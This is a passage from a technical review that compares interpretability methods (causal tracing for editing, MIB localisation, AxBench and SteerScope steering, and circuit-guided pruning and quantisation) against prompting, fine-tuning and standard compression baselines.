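Fact forcing was the most favourable case because Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble tracing. Both start from a noisy subject and raise the probability of the true answer. The added 3.2 points are statistically significant, but so is ROME's added 0.1 in error injection, because the tests covered thousands of edits. The 3.2 points are also less than a tenth of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. Even for this problem, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. A stronger result would have had little practical use anyway,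 because nobody needs to make a model answer correctly about a subject scrambled with noise.

The result held in several other checks. Tracing added at most 2.7 points when they scored edits on reworded prompts, and at most 2 when they scored the effect on neighbouring subjects. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it cannot be explained simply by most facts being spread across many layers. However, all the tests used short English prompts and models of at most six billion parameters, and they measured success immediately after the edit.

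### Overriding a fact from somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored in other layers. This is plausible because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the model's score for "Seattle" before it converts scores into probabilities. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" can make the model answer "Paris", even though the weights that produce "Seattle" have not changed. In a real model, the edit would also affect what later layers add, so the sum would not be this simple. But ROME chooses the new value by testing the whole model's answer, so it can compensate for what the other layers contribute.

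Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues found that edits also worked well outside the middle layers. They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

If edits often override stored facts, a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor found where the network stored the fact. This limits Orgad and colleagues' argument that a successful intervention helps confirm the finding it was based on. An intervention supports a claim about location only if it works better there than elsewhere, and researchers in many earlier studies intervened only at the location they had already identified.

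Hase and colleagues still defend causal tracing as a way to learn where activations carry information. They credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Averaged tracing results may also suggest a reasonable default range of layers, even if tracing an individual fact doesn't improve on that default. But trying several layers on a sample of facts can also provide a default, without any tracing. The best layer also depends on the goal. Edits to late layers did worse on most measures but did less damage to the model's general description of the subject.

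Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) traced facts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and chose layers 3 to 10 for their MEMIT edits. They also compared eight ranges of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each, which tests the choice of layers more directly than tracing does.

### Better ways to locate things

Causal tracing may just be a poor method of localisation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares localisation methods on the same models and tasks. One task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a pear to", where the answer is "Anna". The others are arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

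In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that performs the task. Mueller and colleagues leave the circuit running normally and replace all other activations with those from a contrasting prompt. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the difference between the scores of two competing answers, and "nothing" means that they have replaced every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers one answer to the other as strongly as the whole model does. They measure this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method cannot do well merely by including most of the network. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, for which they can check the answer directly.

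Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of changing a component's activation, and mask optimisation learns which components to keep. The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable inside an activation, such as the position of the right answer, and change it. Distributed alignment search, which is trained with examples of the variable, did best here, while SAE features were no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable.

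Some localisation methods are therefore measurably better than others. But MIB scores them by swapping activations while the model runs, and causal tracing predicts the results of restoring activations but failed to predict the results of changing weights. A test like the one by Hase and colleagues would be needed to show whether a method with a high MIB score predicts the results of changing weights any better.

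### Editing where the model looks up facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed weights and found a case where location matters. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods measure only a component's effect on the final answer, and so favour components that extract a fact and put it into words, because many facts pass through them. Editing those components can change the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the fact available to others. They therefore targeted the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

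For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. This method does not work for more varied facts because there is no small set of answers for a probe to choose from. For those facts, they first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

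The researchers fine-tuned only the fact-lookup components to replace 16 or 64 facts at a time in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. For comparison, they applied the same training to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components, to all MLP layers and to the whole model. The fact-lookup, causal-tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters. Edits to the lookup layers held up best when the researchers asked about the facts in multiple-choice form, or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half came back. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

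Guo and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changes the answer, and edits in many parts of the network can do that by overriding the stored fact. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer returns when someone changes the question or retrains the model, which should be more likely if the old fact is still in place. On this evidence, localisation is more useful for making an edit last than for changing the answer initially.

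The depth of the lookup layers could also explain the result, since Hase and colleagues found that depth matters a great deal in editing. Guo and colleagues compared this group of MLP layers with randomly chosen MLP layers, but not with a block at a similar depth chosen without any analysis. If such a block did equally well, the useful advice would be to edit fairly early layers, without needing to find the lookup mechanism.

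### Random controls at the same depth

The conclusion from such a comparison depends on the control. If editing only the located components works better than training the whole model, then restricting the change helps, though perhaps only because fewer weights change. If it also works better than editing an equal number of random components, then the choice of components matters, but the advantage may still come from which layers they are in. Testing for this requires a control with the same number of random components from each layer as the located set.

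In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used such a control, although they studied refusals instead of facts. They set rows of weight matrices to zero, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. They used attribution methods to choose rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests more than they push it towards complying with matching harmless ones. If the method is right, removing these rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests.

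After Eswar and colleagues removed the rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.6% of harmful requests about crime. It refused 26.4% on average when they removed the same number of random rows from each layer. Removing the chosen rows also produced more refusals in the other four categories, by 46 to 77 percentage points. They had picked the settings that produced the most refusals with the chosen rows, then reused those settings for the random rows. But even with settings picked for random rows, the model refused only 5% to 38% of requests, so the search for good settings does not explain the gap.

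Edits for the crime and hate categories lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points, and edits for medical and legal requests ruined the model's general abilities. The control therefore shows that the choice of rows within a layer matters, but not that these edits are a good way to make a model refuse.

A second attribution method, integrated gradients, also produced refusals, but only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their rows are sufficient for the effect, not that they are necessary or the only ones. Rows chosen by attribution can beat random rows at the same depth even if many other places would work just as well.

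The audit also casts doubt on an easier test of localisation, checking whether a method gives the same ranking on different samples of data. Ranking rows by their average activation gave almost identical results with 8 texts and with 128. Yet removing the 30% of rows this method ranked least important raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about 140,000. Perplexity was 98 when the rows were chosen by integrated gradients, whose rankings were less stable.

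Friedman and Song reversed the usual order for facts and used an edit to locate features. They made a MEMIT edit, then looked for features that appeared or disappeared, using a relative of the SAE that they had not retrained on the edited model. They tested these features on 24 facts by changing them in the unedited model, and compared the effect with that of changing the same number of features chosen at random or by their overall influence on the answer. The features found through the edit moved the answers' scores much more than random ones. The top 5% of those that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for features chosen by influence. Choosing features by influence, which requires no edit, lowered the old answer's score by about as much or more.

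## Steering measured against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering a model requires choosing a direction and a strength. Several benchmarks now test whether steering works better than prompting or fine-tuning.

### Where the direction comes from

The difference of means is the simplest method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) computes a steering direction as the difference between the average activation for 72 responses that contain a concept and the average for 72 that do not. This requires no training, and nobody tests how the direction affects the model's output before steering with it.

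To steer a model towards baseball with an SAE, a user searches the feature labels, usually written by a language model, and takes the direction of a feature whose label matches. This requires no labelled examples of baseball, but it works only if the feature's label is right.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction w for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. To detect the concept, it gives each token's activation hᵢ the score aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). During training, it adds a multiple of w to every activation, where the multiple is the average of the k highest scores in the text. Training adjusts w to make the example responses more likely, and penalises the scores outside the top k so that they shrink towards zero. Unlike the difference of means, w therefore depends partly on its effect on the model's output.

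All three methods then add the same vector at every token, whereas newer methods adapt to the input. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. PSR learns a direction and a gate that calculates how much of the direction to add from each token's activation. One version, A-PSR, does this at every layer, and another, S-PSR, does it at a single layer. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the model's current activations.

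### Setting the strength

The strength α in h + αd matters as much as the direction, because too little has no effect and too much ruins the text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), a model steered too strongly towards yoga gave "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as the title of a favourite song. The right α also differs between methods, models and layers.

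Wu and colleagues set α to a factor times the direction's largest activation on a set of texts, so a factor of 1 adds about as much of the direction as the strongest natural example contains. For each concept, they generated responses to ten instructions at each of 14 factors, chose the factor that did best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Raising the factor always made responses less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, it first increased the presence of the concept and then reduced it.

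### AxBench

AxBench contains 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues sampled from the labels of SAE features for Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B models. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working a concept into its response. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction.

Another language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

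3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring and printed some responses. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 because it ignored the question.

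The judge is only moderately reliable. According to Yang and colleagues, its ratings in AxBench correlated at 0.58 with those of human raters, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters. This is adequate for averages over hundreds of concepts, but the rating of a single response is not very informative.

The table gives scores averaged over two layers in each model. Detection is a separate test of how well a method distinguishes texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. It is scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

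| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection accuracy | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

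Prompting steered best, and fine-tuning came second. Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and the difference of means beat the SAE on 58.7%. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698, but at layer 20 of the larger model it scored 0.630 to prompting's 1.075.

Whether fine-tuning ranks above steering depends partly on what counts as steering. LoReFT learns a low-rank change to a model's activations without changing its weights. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues class it as steering. If LoReFT counts as steering, then a steering method beat LoRA in AxBench, though it did not beat prompting.

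The SAE's poor result is surprising because every concept came from the label of an SAE feature. Wu and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to these automatically generated labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

### Features that predict and features that control

The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts about equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of the difference of means. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so detecting concepts in these synthetic texts is fairly easy.

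A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor choice for steering. Take the earlier example of an activation (z + n, n), where z is +1 or −1 depending on the concept and n is unrelated noise with variance 1. A probe in the direction (1, −1) computes (z + n) − n = z, so it is always right. The difference of means points along (1, 0), and a probe in that direction is right only 84% of the time if n is normally distributed. But the difference of means is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) turns an activation without the concept into exactly what it would have been with it. Adding (2, −2), which is along the first probe's direction, moves the first coordinate by the same amount but also shifts the second by two standard deviations. If later layers read the text's formality from the second coordinate, this also changes the formality.

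Bhalla and colleagues steered four models of up to eight billion parameters towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on open-ended prompts like "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Their probes classified every training and test example correctly for all topics and models. Yet steering with the probes required much larger changes to the activations, relative to the activations' size, than the best method did.

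The best method was usually the logit lens. A language model uses a matrix to convert its final residual-stream vector into next-token scores. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation, so each of its features is the score of one token. To steer, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score for a word like "coffee" and converted the result back into an activation with a pseudo-inverse. Raising a word's score directly gave the lens an advantage in their test, which counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared. The lens could not make the model write in French, because no single token stands for that.

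The difference of means also required large changes, so the geometry in the two-coordinate example cannot be the whole explanation. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and the difference of means both learned accidental patterns in the training sentences. They also suggest that probes, difference-of-means vectors and SAE features mostly represent text the model has already read, whereas the lens represents what it will write next. In support of this, the lens directions were nearly perpendicular to the SAE directions for the same topic, even where both worked. Some SAE labels were also wrong. For example, a feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans.

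Every method had a worse trade-off between success and coherent text than asking the model to talk about the topic. At strengths that kept the text about as coherent as normal, steering with the logit lens or a refinement of it succeeded in 50% to 60% of cases.

### Better-chosen SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because its labels were poor. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored the predictions against the real tags, penalizing false positives heavily. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

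They steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping a feature's coefficient at α and kept the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Clamping changes the activation from h to h + (α − a)d, where a is the original coefficient and d is the feature's direction, so the change is smaller for a token that already activates the feature. They tried 20 strengths for each pair. On several forums, the scores were about as high as AxBench's LoRA score and far above its SAE score.

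The LoRA comparison is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their tags. They took its score from AxBench, where it is an average over AxBench's own concepts. The tags seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also averaged their own score over the 50 pairs their procedure picked as best, while the LoRA average includes concepts that nobody selected for being easy.

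They present choosing a strength for each feature as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so choosing strengths individually cannot explain the higher scores.

The evidence that selection matters is better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their original labels, they got low scores like those in AxBench, so the different set-up alone does not explain the new scores. The features their procedure selected steered better than random ones even with the original labels. On the concept score alone, steering with the selected features came close to prompting. The judge may have underrated this steering, because it gave a concept score of 0 when a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

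However, the procedure finds concepts that suit the SAE's best features, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. The result does not establish how often a good feature exists for a given concept. The procedure also requires labelled data, which removes the SAE's main advantage over supervised methods. Anyone with posts tagged "baseball" could compute a difference of means or train ReFT-r1 on them, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test those alternatives on their tags.

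They concede that steering still performed worse than prompting, and that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for building products. For example, if amplifying a feature makes the model write about baseball, the feature has something to do with baseball, regardless of which texts were used to label it.

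### Side effects and other languages

AxBench's score covers relevance and fluency but not other effects, such as whether steering towards baseball makes a model worse at mathematics. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, to cover more of these effects. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models: 19 steering methods (including LoReFT), two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

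Eleven of the measures track side effects, such as changes in knowledge, mathematical ability, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks, and needless refusals. Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each measure by its range, counting improvements as negative losses, and average the eleven results. A combined side effect of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of ten percentage points.

Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but they all had a larger combined side effect. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and caused an average degradation of 0.12. It also beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, so including more side effects in the comparison changed the conclusion.

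The result does not depend much on giving all eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in 99.92% of them on the 9B model, no other method had both a higher concept score and smaller side effects than prompting. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure was 92% on the 9B model and 89% on the 2B model. A-PSR has a higher concept score than prompting but larger side effects, which a user who cares most about the concept appearing could reasonably accept.

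Yang and colleagues then tested methods built on English examples by giving the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 9B model on 50 concepts. Concept gains and relevance losses are changes from the unsteered model on the scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the gain in AxBench's overall score that remained in the other languages.

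| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Relevance loss: English / other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 95% |
| Prompting, one fixed sentence | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 94% |
| Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 88% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 / 1.13 | 0.39 / 0.59 | 80% |
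| HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 76% |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 61% |

The methods' effect on the concept mostly carried over to other languages, but relevance fell more. On the 2B model, the loss of relevance was larger in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare. FLAS, another learned method, was an exception on that model because its concept gain also dropped, from 1.06 to 0.47.

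The fixed sentence tells the model to include content related to the concept even if it makes no sense. On the 9B model, this instruction increased the concept score slightly more than A-PSR did, so a strong effect does not require access to the model's activations. A-PSR's advantage was that its responses stayed more relevant.

A-PSR also needs labelled data, whereas prompting needs no examples. With 144 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the overall score on English instructions by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting. In a separate test with only 24 examples, A-PSR gained 0.91 and prompting gained 1.06. A-PSR is not a complete alternative to prompting either, because its designers made it to imitate the effect of a prompt, and Yang and colleagues trained it with the same instructions that they used as prompts.

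### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Side effects might be smaller if steering changed only the components responsible for a behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to find those components and then edits their weights. It computes a difference of means v for each layer's attention output or MLP output, and treats each attention head and MLP neuron separately.

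Let W be the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, h its input, and v̂ the vector v scaled to length 1. The edit should change the output only along v̂, so it has the form λv̂kᵀ, where k is an input direction of length 1. Sun and colleagues choose k so that the change is largest on the inputs where the component already writes most along v̂, which gives k = Wᵀv̂ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖. If the component originally wrote an amount s = v̂ᵀWh along v̂, it now writes

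s (1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖).

The edit therefore strengthens or weakens a component's existing contribution along v̂. If the component writes nothing along v̂ for some input, the edit adds nothing, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector whatever the input.

The size of λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. To keep the edit small and confined to a few components, Sun and colleagues set

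λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a)),

where ρ controls the total amount of editing and a controls how many components it leaves alone. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

Sun and colleagues compared this method with the best existing steering method at settings that reduced performance on other tasks equally. They report improvements of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. These results suggest that spreading a change over selected components works better than adding one vector everywhere, but they do not show that it works better than prompting.

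The edited model also runs on standard software with no extra computation, unlike a model whose activations have to be changed at every step. This advantage is small when the steering vector is constant, because an engineer can add the vector to a bias. Changing the steering strength then means writing new weights.

### Where steering has an advantage

The clearest advantage of steering over prompting is its adjustable strength. A user can ask in the prompt for a little more about baseball, but cannot set the amount with a number or raise it in small, even steps. With steering, a developer can measure the intended effect and the side effects at each of 14 strengths, then choose a strength where both are acceptable. The side effects generally grow with the intended effect, and the developer has to repeat the measurements for each new model and method.

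Steering can also have a strong effect on a model that follows instructions poorly. On the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 in English, compared with 0.96 for the tailored prompt and 0.77 for the fixed sentence. Bhalla and colleagues could steer GPT-2 Small but could not use prompting on it, because it was not trained to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models specifically to respond to prompts. This matters when judging how much a method reveals about a network, but it matters less to someone choosing a tool, who benefits from that training without having to do it.

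AxBench and SteerScope both use only Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small by current standards, and their results differ on what happens as models grow. In AxBench, prompting's score at layer 20 rose from 0.731 on the smaller model to 1.075 on the larger one, while the difference of means and ReFT-r1 stayed far behind. In SteerScope's English test, both methods improved, with A-PSR rising from 0.95 to 1.18 and prompting from 0.84 to 1.03. Two sizes from one model family are too few to predict which method would do better on a much larger model.

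## Compression measured against standard pruning and quantisation

Compression is a good test of practical control because engineers can compare methods on models of the same size. Someone who knows which parts of a network matter should be able to delete or round off the others with less damage than a simple rule would.

### Early work on attention heads

In 2019, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for 4 of those 8 the change was an improvement. To remove many heads at once, they ranked the heads by the average of |h·∂L/∂h|, where h is a head's output and L is the model's loss. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if h were set to zero. They could remove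 about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss of quality. Removing half of BERT's heads made it at most 17.5% faster.

Elena Voita and colleagues, also in 2019, first identified what the heads did. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some to grammatically related words such as a verb and its subject, and some to the rarest word in the sentence. They then trained a switch for each head, with a penalty for every head left on. In one English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. The heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last. This is evidence that the roles were real, but training determined which heads to remove, so knowing the roles did not help with the compression.

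*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) applied attribution to single neurons. Its method ranks the neurons in each layer by their contribution to one task and deletes the lowest-ranked ones, without further training. It beat the other pruning methods in most of the comparisons, but it requires a separate pruned model for each task.

### The standard pruning rules

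Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It works on small networks but badly on large language models. Wanda, a method from 2023, also takes the inputs into account. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) sets out, it scores the weight from input j to output i by

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over a sample of text. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has size 1, while another is 0.2 and its input has size 10. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2, but Wanda deletes the 0.5, because it contributes less to the output.

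SparseGPT deletes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to minimise ‖WX − W′X‖², the change in a layer's outputs on sample text. ROME minimises a quantity of the same form, and both methods use the covariance of the layer's inputs. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), SparseGPT removed 50% to 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, with little increase in perplexity. Wanda does about as well without adjusting the remaining weights.

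These rules score each matrix separately, but attention multiplies the outputs of two matrices, the queries and keys, to determine which tokens to read. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scored the weights of both matrices together. With half of those weights deleted, this reduced the error in the query–key products by an average of 60% across 15 models. The benefit for the whole model varied, so even a large reduction in one operation's error did not reliably predict the quality of the text.

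Zeroing scattered weights rarely makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, so engineers also remove whole heads, neurons or layers. ShortGPT, a standard layer-dropping method from 2024, computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer, then deletes the layers that change the stream's direction least.

### Outliers and quantisation

Quantisation divides the range of a set of numbers into evenly spaced levels and rounds each number to the nearest level. With 8 bits there are 256 levels. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If the set also includes 60, the levels are about 0.24 apart, and all the numbers between −1 and 1 share about nine of them.

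Tim Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that, in language models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, a few dimensions of the residual stream carried values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. A matrix product is a sum over input dimensions, so their method, LLM.int8(), can compute the terms for the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the others, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8. This halved the memory needed for models of up to 175 billion parameters with no measurable loss in performance.

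AWQ (2023), by Ji Lin and colleagues, protects the weights that multiply large activations. It multiplies those weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s, which leaves their product unchanged. If the rounding steps stay the same size, the rounding error in the output shrinks by the factor s. Choosing which weights to protect by activation size worked much better than choosing by weight size. AWQ stores weights in about 4 bits instead of 16, and in Lin and colleagues' measurements it ran more than three times as fast as a common 16-bit implementation.

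Later studies traced some of the largest activations to their source. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found a few "massive activations", some of them 100,000 times larger than typical ones, mostly at the first token. Setting them to zero ruined the model's performance, but fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing, which suggests that they act as a constant bias. Mengxia Yu and colleagues then found that a single weight in an early MLP layer can produce such an activation. Deleting this "super weight" raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Storing a few such values precisely takes almost no memory and made simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods.

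### Attention sinks and retrieval heads

A model that reads a long text also needs memory for its cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For Llama-2-7B with 16-bit numbers, the cache takes half a megabyte per token, or about 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Deleting the oldest entries saves memory, but the model writes nonsense once the entries for the first few tokens are gone.

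Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues explained why in 2023. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first tokens. The researchers called these tokens attention sinks. With a window of the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered this to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered more than their content. The researchers' method, StreamingLLM, handled texts of four million tokens with a cache of fixed size and ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at each step. However, the model cannot use text that has left the window.

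Some heads need that older text. Wenhao Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than 5% of heads do most of the copying of facts from distant parts of a text, and that disabling these "retrieval heads" makes the model invent answers. DuoAttention, also from 2024, keeps the full cache only for heads that need it and stores just the sinks and recent tokens for the others. It cut memory by up to 2.55 times in models where each head has its own cache and by up to 1.67 times where heads share one, with little loss of accuracy on long texts. To find the heads that need the full cache, DuoAttention trains a gate for each head on synthetic retrieval tasks, which worked better than inspecting attention patterns.

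Whether these savings count as successes of interpretability depends on how broadly one defines the term. Zhang and colleagues include measuring the size of activations and comparing consecutive layers among their methods of localisation, and by that definition nearly all of them qualify. But the work on outliers and sinks mostly began as engineering diagnosis after a compression method failed. The work on retrieval heads has the best claim to be interpretability, because researchers identified what the heads do and tested it by disabling them. In all of these cases, it was enough to know fairly shallow facts about the network, such as which heads attend to distant tokens or which values are large, without knowing what those values represent.

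### Choosing weights to protect with circuits

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, started from methods of finding circuits. One such method estimates the importance of an activation by multiplying its gradient by the difference between a normal and a corrupted run. They applied the same idea to weights, with the quantised model as the corrupted version. Their method, TACQ, gives each weight W the score

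|W| · |∂L/∂W| · |W_q − W|,

where W_q is its value after rounding. The last two factors estimate how much rounding this weight would change the loss, and the first two estimate the effect of deleting it. TACQ keeps the roughly 0.35% of weights with the highest scores at 16 bits. It quantises the rest with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding to compensate for the error.

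The table compares it with plain GPTQ and three mixed-precision methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All methods used sample data from the task.

| Method | Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K | Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
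| Unquantised | 16 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 16 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 26.8 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 56.3 | 52.0 |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.15 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| SPQR | 2.14 | 25.9 | 1.2 | 3.14 | 58.7 | 55.0 |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 34.8 | 20.1 | 3.125 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| TACQ | 2.10 | 49.2 | 36.1 | 3.12 | 63.3 | 67.1 |

TACQ's advantage is large at about 2 bits and small at about 3, where its lead over SliM-LLM on GSM8K is within the variation between runs. At 2 bits, it was the only method that could turn questions into working database queries. It got 21.9% correct, compared with 67.6% for the original model. SPQR may look worse than it is, because Xiao and colleagues had to use an unusual 1-bit setting to match the other methods' size.

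A worked example shows how much memory this saves. If a share r of the weights stays at high precision and the rest use N bits, the average is

N(1 − r) + 32r bits per weight,

because each protected weight needs space for its position as well as its value. Take 8 billion weights, N = 2 and r = 0.0035. The full model needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the quantised one needs 2.105 × 8 billion bits, or 2.1 gigabytes. The 28 million protected weights account for only 0.11 gigabytes of that. At 3 bits the total is 3.1 gigabytes. GPTQ needs 4 bits, or 4 gigabytes, to reach about the same accuracy on MMLU, at 63.0%. On this test, choosing the right weights therefore saves a bit more than a fifth of the memory. But someone using any of the other methods at 2 bits would gain more accuracy on MMLU by keeping that method and spending one more gigabyte on a third bit than by switching to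 TACQ at 2 bits.

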